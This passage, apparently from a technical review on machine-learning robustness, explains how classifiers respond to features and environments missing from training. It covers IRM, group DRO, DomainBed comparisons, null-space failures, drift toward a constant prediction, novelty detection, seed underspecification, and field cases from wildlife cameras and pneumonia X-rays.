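IRM scored within about six points of the greyscale network without being given the information that colour was the problem. Later results were less encouraging. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes equally simple environments, with two yes-or-no features, in which the practical version of IRM finds a worse rule than ordinary training does. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar coloured-digit test with 5,000 examples per environment. Ordinary training scored 27.2%, and IRM scored lower. The paper's own method scored highest, at 45.2%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

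### Group DRO

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, needs more help from people, who must assign every training example to a group. It minimises

max over groups g of R_g,

where R_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses. It then updates the model, multiplying each example's gradient by the weight of its group. In Waterbirds the groups are the four combinations of bird and background, so the network cannot achieve a good score by sacrificing the 56 waterbirds on land.

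Group DRO has little effect if the network fits every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but worst-group accuracy on a set of celebrity faces stayed at 41.1%. Adding a strong penalty on large weights raised the Waterbirds figure to 84.6%. Accuracy on small groups was still much lower for new images than for training images, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

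A final comparison used the best settings found for each method. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for training that drew equally from all four groups, and 91.4% for group DRO. Most of the gain came from giving the rare groups more influence, which anyone with the group labels can do. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO.

Group DRO's results depend on how the groups are defined. If the groups were the two training environments of Colored MNIST, a model trained with group DRO would still rely on colour, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both. The method protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups it trained on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds group,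 and most of the methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy.

### Features that the environments do not vary

IRM can reject colour only because its link with the label differs between the training environments. If colour matched the label 80% of the time in both, the rule found by ordinary training would incur no penalty, and IRM would return the same rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting one dataset at random has this effect, because both halves follow the same distribution.

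The problem is even harder when no animal in any environment wears an ear tag. Two models that differ only in their response to tags give the same output on every training example, so they have the same loss and the same slope in every environment, whatever the value of λ. Group DRO cannot separate them either, because it has no group of tagged animals to weight more heavily. The learner's default decides between the two models, as in ordinary training.

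*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) is a theoretical study of invariant sets, which are sets of features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The direct causes of the label form such a set, but so does any larger set that leaves out the label's effects. For example, "body shape" and "body shape and ear tag" would both be invariant. The direct causes are just the smallest invariant set, and only if the environments meet two conditions. Choosing the smallest set is a preference for rules with few features, like the one Aaronson and colleagues studied, and does not come from the data.

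Training on more environments usually helps. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) notes that adding environments reduces the number of invariant sets. But a model trained on photographs from a thousand farms still could not learn what an ear tag means if none of those farms used them.

### How many environments IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs even when the misleading features vary. In their model, core features have a fixed relation to the label, while the averages of d_e environmental features depend on both the label and the environment. They assume unlimited examples from each of E environments, so a shortage of data cannot explain any failure.

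If the inputs are a linear function of these features, then under mild conditions IRM's best solution is the rule that uses only the core features exactly when

E > d_e.

With fewer environments, some rule that uses environmental features also meets IRM's condition and has a lower training loss, so IRM prefers it.

Suppose the environmental features are ground colour and sky brightness, each with random variation of variance 1. For cows, they average 0.9 and 0.3 in the first country, and 0.3 and 0.9 in the second. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these. Each feature is more informative in one country than in the other, but their sum averages 1.2 for cows in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both countries, so the sum appears invariant. In a third country where both features average 0.9 for cows, the sum would average 1.8, which would show that it is not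 invariant.

Each new environment can rule out one such combination. Photographs have far more than two environmental features, but few datasets have more than a handful of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a rule using only environmental features can meet IRM's condition and, if those features are informative enough, make fewer training errors than the best rule based on core features.

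For non-linear models, a rule can be constructed that looks invariant in training but is not. It uses only the core features when an input's environmental features are close to those of a training environment, and all the features otherwise, as ordinary training would. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features, d_e, grows. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, the rule gives the same answers as ordinary training on nearly all inputs. If the link between the environmental features and the label is also reversed strongly enough there, the rule misclassifies almost all inputs.

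Like "cat XOR pixel colour", the construction proves that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because red and green versions of every digit occur in training, and only their proportions change in the test.

### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, papers had reported that many specialised methods did better than ordinary training, but they used different networks and chose settings in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their testbed, *DomainBed*, contains seven image collections, each divided into several environments, or domains. In one collection, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. The researchers held out one domain at a time for testing, trained on the others and tried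 20 settings for each method. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

The table shows four of the methods. CORAL makes the features' averages and covariances match across domains. The columns differ in whether the researchers chose settings using held-back images from the training domains or images from the test domain, which would normally be unavailable.

| Method | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test domain | All seven collections, settings chosen on training domains | All seven collections, settings chosen on test domain |
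|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. IRM had a clear advantage on Colored MNIST only when they chose settings using images from the test domain. When the domain with reversed colours is held out, a rule based on colour scores about 85% on the remaining domains, while a rule based on shape scores at most 75%. Anyone who chooses settings by accuracy on those domains will therefore discard the models in which IRM worked.

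This tie does not show that ordinary training is sound. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether it is "simply as bad as every other alternative", and ordinary training scored only 47.2% on photographs from wildlife cameras. They also note that, apart from Colored MNIST, the datasets mainly change what the images look like, not how they relate to labels. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls the first kind of change a diversity shift and the second a correlation shift. A sketch has features that no training photograph had, and an invariance penalty cannot determine how important they are, so a tie is unsurprising. The networks used for ordinary images were also pretrained, and pretraining may have covered some of the features missing from the training domains.

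Averages across domains can also hide large failures. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well on the Colored MNIST domains where colour usually matches the label and very badly on the one where it usually does not. Adding a domain with a weaker link between colour and label in the usual direction left this gap in place, but adding one with a reversed link closed most of it.

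In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues looked for the source of the errors. In their version of Colored MNIST, each domain gives the digits its own random colours, so the colours in a new domain are unfamiliar. Most methods, including ordinary training, misclassified more than 80% of the images in unseen domains. Their features no longer revealed which training domain an image came from, but did distinguish the unseen domains. A new linear classifier could still separate the digits in the unseen domains, so the networks had kept the information about shape. One method reached an error of 9% when its penalty was set to just the right strength.

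Their results on tumour images from five hospitals suggest a different remedy, which is to use pretrained features. Ordinary training from random weights had an error of 28.7% on the test hospital. Training only the last layer of a pretrained network reduced the error to 7.0%. IRM on the same frozen features had an error of 8.1%, so the pretrained features made much more difference than the choice of training method.

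### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In recent studies, some methods have beaten ordinary training on DomainBed, but IRM is not among them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared methods on the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training averaged 83.8%, CORAL 83.5% and IRM 81.1%. Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients across domains, reached 85.5%.

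*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method beats ordinary training on all five non-synthetic collections. But it chose the method's settings using data from the test domain, so the result does not show how well the method would do on a new domain with no labelled examples. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that ensembles and weight averaging consistently beat ordinary training. Ensembles combine the predictions of several networks (18 here), while weight averaging merges the networks into one. Both take much more computation to train, but they don't require labels showing which environment each example came from.

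Such rankings are of uncertain value. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that comparing methods only by average accuracy can mislead, and that collections with four or six domains are too small for comparing methods on the worst few per cent of domains.

### Keeping several rules and asking for labels

All these methods return a single rule, even when several fit the training data equally well. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed keeping more than one. If animal and ground always match in training, a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground give different labels only for new photographs, such as one of a cow in the desert. One correct label for such a photograph is enough to choose between the rules.

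The DivDis method needs unlabelled inputs from the new setting. It trains a network with several output layers, called heads, that share one set of features. Every head must fit the training labels, and a penalty pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs towards statistical independence. Maximising disagreement would work less well, because a rule and its opposite disagree everywhere while using the same feature. Someone then labels the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the head with the most correct answers becomes the final model.

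Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds without the exceptions, so that background predicted the label perfectly in training. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently, both of which presumably relied on the background by default. Training the independent networks and then asking for labels gave only 36.0%, since labels can't be used to select a good rule that neither network has learned. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than last-layer retraining or ordinary training did with 128.

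It does not always outperform other methods. On the celebrity faces, where the training data did include exceptions, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A method that retrains with extra weight on examples an earlier model got wrong reached 81.1%, but its developers used group labels to choose its settings. Without those labels, that method's accuracy fell to 40.6%.

Related methods differ mainly in how they make the rules diverse. Teney and coauthors (2021) push the rules to respond to different directions in a pretrained network's features. Pagliardini and coauthors (2022) train the rules one after another, each to disagree with the earlier ones on the new inputs. When Lee and colleagues implemented Teney's method themselves, it scored 33.4% on the version of the Waterbirds task without exceptions.

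A label from the new setting can distinguish between rules that no penalty on the training outputs can. No training photograph shows an ear tag, so the rules "cow" and "cow XOR ear tag" give the same outputs in training and receive the same penalty. Unlabelled photographs of tagged animals cannot settle which rule is correct either. One photograph of a tagged cow labelled as a cow rules out "cow XOR ear tag", which would classify it as not a cow.

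This still depends on the right photographs and the right pair of rules. If half the animals in the new photographs wear tags, equally often among cows and camels, these two rules give statistically independent answers, which is what DivDis rewards. But the two heads might instead learn to use shape and ground colour, and then nobody would learn how tags affect the chosen rule. If the unlabelled photographs contain no tagged animals, the two rules agree on every photograph, and nothing in them would lead DivDis to test for tags.

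## Experiments on how trained networks respond to new features

A network that never saw a tagged animal in training still gives an answer when it receives a photograph of one. To explain such answers, researchers look at the *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Suppose the last layer of a network receives three activations, for head shape, leg shape and yellow patches, and computes a score for "cow":

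score = 2 · head + 1 · legs + c · yellow + 0.2.

An ordinary cow has the activations (1, 1, 0) and scores 3.2. Adding a yellow ear tag changes the activations to (1, 1, 1). If c, the weight on the third activation, is 0, the score stays at 3.2. If c is −4, perhaps because yellow patches in training were usually sand under a camel, the tag lowers the score to −0.8. If thick fog reduces all three activations to zero, the score is 0.2 for any animal. Experiments have found all three responses in trained networks. The output can stay the same, change in a way the new feature does not justify, or revert to a constant.

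### Changes that fall in the null space

The *null space* of a layer is the set of changes to its input that leave its weighted sums unchanged. With c = 0, the null space of the small example contains (0, 0, 1), which adds a yellow patch. It also contains (1, −2, 0), a change in two familiar features whose effects cancel.

Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don't forget the nullspace!*, identified a way for classifiers to fail on new domains, in which the test images lie in the null space of the features the network learned from the training domains. They found this failure in several networks and five image collections, including rotated handwritten digits, wildlife camera photographs and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects.

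In the unused directions that Melamed and colleagues studied, weights left over from random initialization make the output change steeply. Weight decay can shrink those weights and turn the directions into a null space, where changes to the input don't affect the output.

As a remedy, Idnani and colleagues projected each intermediate activation onto the directions most useful for training accuracy and discarded the rest. This consistently improved performance on new domains. Discarding a component exactly in the null space would not have changed the output, so some of the discarded components had presumably been disturbing it. The projection removes that disturbance, but it does not enable the network to interpret new features.

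### Drifting towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that as inputs become stranger, a network's output approaches the *optimal constant solution*. This is the single answer f that minimises the average training loss when the network may not look at the input:

(1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ).

For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the constant answer that minimizes the training loss is the mix of labels in the training data. If 70% of the training photographs showed cows, that answer is "cow with probability 70%". With squared error, it is the average label.

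The researchers tested the idea on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The changes between training and test data included noise, blur, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in another country. To measure how much each test set differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more a test set differed, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and Transformers. The reviews are weaker evidence because the researchers kept only the test reviews that a model had misclassified, and a model is probably less confident about those anyway.

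"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" (Kang et al., 2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift toward the best constant, which is the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. The paper traces this drift to two causes, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. First, rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs made the activations fall increasingly outside the main directions of the later layers' weights, so the weighted sums shrank from layer to layer. Second, the bias terms alone produced an output close to the best constant when a late layer's input was set to zero. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern on sketches and artistic renditions.

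Shrinking outputs alone would also make a classifier's probabilities more even, whether or not they matched the best constant prediction. But some of the networks predicted an average and a spread, and their predicted spread was larger on unfamiliar inputs, as it would be if they were moving toward the best constant prediction.

A theoretical analysis of simplified ReLU networks partly supports the idea that networks predict close to the best constant on unfamiliar inputs. In very deep and wide networks, gradient descent produces layers that respond strongly to only about one direction, so the signal from most unfamiliar inputs weakens as it passes through them. With labels coded as ±1, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore matches the best constant only if those examples have the same mix of classes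 as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered digits to cause errors, the activations grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. Another network estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values across the image, moved them away from it, towards older ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This would correspond to c = −4 in the small example, where an unfamiliar input passes through a weight that training had set for another purpose.

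Engineers can choose the constant output by setting the rewards. In one task with ten classes, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. Always naming the same class earns 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less like those in training. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the right answer in their training.

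Language models show a related default on unfamiliar questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B, a model already pretrained on a large text collection, on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to questions on topics the model did not know were split evenly between B and C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's answers approached the same split. When the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D, its answers approached an even spread. The default therefore came only from the unfamiliar part of the later training data.

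In a second task, training the model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions led it to give that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. This required some internal sign of unfamiliarity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) found directions in language models' activations that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Changing the activations along these directions could make a model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent facts about names it did not know.

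### Detectors that notice what is missing

If unfamiliar images produce small activations, then small activations can be used to detect them. A simple novelty detector flags an image when the network's highest class score is low. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that such detectors work mainly because new objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new.

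In one test, a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had about ten activations above 1 for images of those classes, but only about six for images of the other four. To find out which activations were responsible for the difference, the researchers trained another network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains. They blurred the object in each photograph to find the activations that depended on it, then showed the network 857 photographs of seven new kinds of object, including cats and buses.

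The photograph that seemed most novel had a top class score about 7.5 points below the usual score for that class. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the class score accounted for 6.2 of those points. Across all 857 photographs, such features explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

The hypothesis predicts that hiding part of a known object will make it look new. Dietterich and Guyer measured detection by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, so the detector separated them from unblurred novel objects only slightly better than guessing would.

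A detector can therefore also miss an unfamiliar addition to a familiar object. In the small example with c = 0, a detector that flags every score below 2 would flag an ordinary cow in fog, which scores 0.2, but pass a clearly visible cow with an ear tag, which scores 3.2. Dietterich and Guyer draw this conclusion for photographs that contain both a familiar and a novel object, but they did not test it because their blurring experiment left out photographs with several objects. They suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one. That might catch an unfamiliar machine parked beside a cow, but an object finder would probably treat an ear tag as part of the cow.

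With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, adding 80 more classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Novel images still produced smaller activations than familiar ones.

A new object can also escape detection if it shares enough features with a known one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector could flag dogs as new. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Fur and four legs were enough to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so training did not require the network to learn what separates cats from dogs.

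Larger networks reduce this problem slowly. Li and colleagues gave a linear classifier labelled examples of both the familiar and the novel images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of new ImageNet classes.

### Training on a single domain

The dogs in that experiment differed from the cats in ways the training labels never required the network to learn. When all the training images come from one source, such as a single kind of microscope, the network may likewise never have to learn what distinguishes them from images from anywhere else. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) call this *domain-sensitivity collapse* in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. The look of a microscope slide is the same for every class, so it does not help tell the classes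 apart, and weight decay discourages the network from keeping any weight on it.

They trained networks on eight image collections, including tissue slides, satellite images and food photographs. Each ResNet-50 had 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer. In six of the eight collections, these activations varied appreciably along only about as many directions as there were training classes. For example, they varied along about five directions in a network trained on six types of tissue. The exceptions were rocks and household waste, where images vary so much within each class that the activations varied along many more directions.

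*Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* found that, across many architectures and training settings, networks tend to generalise worse to new classes when their activations for familiar objects occupy fewer dimensions.

The proposed remedy, *teacher-guided training*, takes the missing directions from another network. The teacher is DINOv2, which learned from a wide range of images. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's activations and removes the part that separates the classes. The new network must then predict what is left, in addition to the class:

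loss = classification loss + λ · (1 − cos(prediction, remaining teacher activations)).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1 and discard the teacher after training.

The tests used a detector that measures how far an image's activations lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies. The table shows the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over the eight collections.

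| Source of the activations | Unfamiliar images from another domain | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The teacher detects images from other domains almost perfectly but is worse than either ResNet-50 at detecting a new class within the same domain. Teacher-guided training improves both results, although the detector still wrongly flags more than half the familiar images in the new-class test. The benefit depends on the teacher having learned features that the new network lacks. When the new network also started from DINOv2, teacher-guided training reduced the false-alarm rate in the other-domain test only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

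Researchers disagree about how much of the information the network loses. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) states that training on one domain discards all of it. The measurements in the 2026 paper support a weaker claim. In 28 of 30 ordinary training runs on the six most compressed collections, images from outside the training classes still produced more activity outside the main class directions than familiar images did.

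Other detectors use such traces. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that, for large shifts, the activation components that least influence the classifier separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than the full activations do. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026), scoring the leftover directions separately reduced a standard error rate for detecting handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. A new feature can therefore clearly change a network's activations without affecting its answer.

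### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether the training data and method fully determine how a network responds to new features. They trained networks that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices. If the data and method fully determined the response, these networks would all respond the same way. The researchers call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

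One example is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.5, D = 5 and β = 0.4, D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, but the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%. The pair that gradient descent finds depends on the starting value of D.

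The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained version. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
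| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how well it would do on pixelated ones. But pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another. Most of the failure therefore came from what the copies shared, including their architecture and training images.

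Networks with similar accuracy can also give different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. Some of this increase occurs simply because the networks make more errors on ObjectNet, which gives them more ways to disagree.

D'Amour and colleagues came closer to testing a feature missing from training. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in images from four types of camera, then tested them on a fifth type. The copies' performance varied more on the fifth type than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera could not easily explain the difference. For two of the copies, confidence matched accuracy almost equally well on the four familiar types, but clearly better for one than the other on the fifth.

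Random seeds also affect how strongly a model relies on tied features. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

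### What decides between the responses

The same weights can make a network ignore a new feature in one image and revert to a constant output in another. In the small example with c = 0, the tagged cow keeps its score because its head and legs are still visible, but fog hides those features, so the score of the cow in fog is just the bias. A network is therefore more likely to ignore an addition that leaves the familiar features intact, and more likely to revert to a constant when a change destroys them. Weight decay and training on a single, uniform domain make both responses more likely, because they leave the later layers with little weight on anything that did not help to separate the classes.

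A network reacts to a new input when the input reaches weights that are not close to zero. If training shaped those weights for another purpose, as Kang and colleagues suspect for the noisy faces, networks trained on the same data may well make the same mistake. If the weights are left over from random initialization, the reaction varies with the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues show this in a simplified network whose hidden weights stay random. A small shift chosen to harm one copy tripled its error but barely affected another copy with the same accuracy on unshifted data. Little or no weight decay, large input values and deliberate attacks make such reactions more likely.

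The findings on constants and on seeds can both be true of the same networks. For example, given the same image of a cow in fog, two copies of a network might assign "cow" probabilities of 52% and 48%. Both are close to an even guess, but the two copies give different answers. Kang and colleagues measured how far the probabilities were from the constant, averaged over whole test sets, while D'Amour and colleagues mostly compared accuracy and answers. Neither study shows how often the prediction for an individual image moves away from the constant while the average moves towards it.

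There is the least evidence about single new features in otherwise ordinary photographs, because most of these experiments changed the whole image or replaced the object. In the closest test, by Nagarajan and colleagues, a brightened line cut accuracy only when it shared a colour channel with the photograph. A small tag on a clearly visible cow would probably change the answer much less often. To test this, researchers would need to show many networks, trained with different seeds, the same photographs with and without the tag, and record how each network's score changes.

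## Failures observed in wildlife cameras, hospitals and road vehicles

### Wildlife cameras at new locations

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely add one feature to an image and leave everything else alone, but wildlife cameras come closer to this than most field equipment. Each camera stays in one place and heat or movement triggers it, so the background changes little and no photographer chooses the scene. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used images from such cameras to measure how much worse a classifier does in places absent from its training data.

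The cow on the beach also comes from their paper, which shows the labels that a commercial recognition service gave to three photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. It gave a third photograph, in another unusual setting, the label "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are too few to show how often the service makes such errors.

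Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images taken by ten of the cameras on even-numbered days. They then tested it on images taken at the same ten locations on odd-numbered days, and on images from nine new locations. The table shows how often the network named the wrong animal.

| Input to the network | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
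|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new locations, so it probably does not explain the gap in error. Cropping removes most of the background and reduces the gap from 22 points to 11, so the scenery around the animal may account for much of the gap, but not all of it. Lighting and camera angle still affect the cropped images, and cropping also makes the task easier at every location.

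The background varied among the ten training cameras, so it was not strictly an unseen feature. But each location had its own mix of species, so the background was correlated with the species to some extent, and at a new location it took a new value. Other errors look more like rare cases, such as when the network mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon.

In tests by Beery and colleagues, using all the available images per location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped images from new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, although the researchers expected the gap to narrow with many more locations.

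*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real changes between training and test, includes a wildlife-camera test with 182 species and over 200 training cameras. Models are scored by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each species. F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are correct. Averaging over species gives rare animals as much influence as common ones. Despite the large number of training cameras, ordinary training scored 31.0 out of 100 on photographs from new cameras, compared with 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras. Among methods designed to use several environments, CORAL scored 32.8 at the new cameras, group DRO 23.9 and IRM 15.1.

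The ability to find animals transfers to new locations better than the ability to identify their species. In the 2018 study, a detector's average precision fell only from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones. When the researchers combined the pictures from each burst, average precision was about 85% at both. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) used this to develop a practical remedy, in which a general detector first finds the animals and a classifier then learns the local species from a small set of labelled images from the new region.

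Labels from the new region are essential when it has species that were absent from training. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) was the first dataset designed to test classifiers in a new region with a different set of species. A standard classifier has no output for a species outside its list, so it must give a wrong name however well it detects the animal's features. If the new species has stripes and no training animal did, the classifier will not have learned that feature either.

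*WildIng* (2026) still uses the images from the Southwest, along with photographs from Africa, to test a model designed to handle changes of region. The habitat changes from savanna in the African photographs to semi-arid desert and woodland in the American ones. The cameras may also differ, but the American dataset does not specify its camera models.

### Pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from

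Hospitals differ in equipment, procedures and patients, as camera sites differ in scenery and animals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested the networks on X-rays from both sources and on 3,807 X-rays from hospitals in Indiana. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without.

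| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their pooled X-rays, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Pooling made the task easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled with pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. In the pooled test set, roughly 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that gives all Mount Sinai X-rays the same high score and all NIH X-rays the same low score therefore correctly ranks about 73% of pairs made up of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. Most of the other pairs are ties, which count as half correct. Zech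 and colleagues found that this rule has an AUROC of 0.861.

The networks could easily have learned such a rule. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify NIH without the token.

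To test whether the link between hospital and disease caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five per cent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
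|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the model did about equally well inside and outside those hospitals. As the link between hospital and disease grew stronger, the model scored higher on data from the training hospitals, and the gap between those scores and its Indiana scores widened. This is unusually good evidence for field data, because the researchers varied the link while keeping the hospitals, the number of patients and the overall rate of disease fixed. The Indiana scores are imprecise, though, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

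The hospital was therefore a tied feature, and the model gave it too much weight. Yet in the first table, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana, despite its large drop. A drop shows that the score at the training hospitals overstated how well the model would do elsewhere, but does not by itself show that another model would do better there. The models trained on a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospitals. Performance was significantly worse outside the training hospitals in three of the five comparisons.

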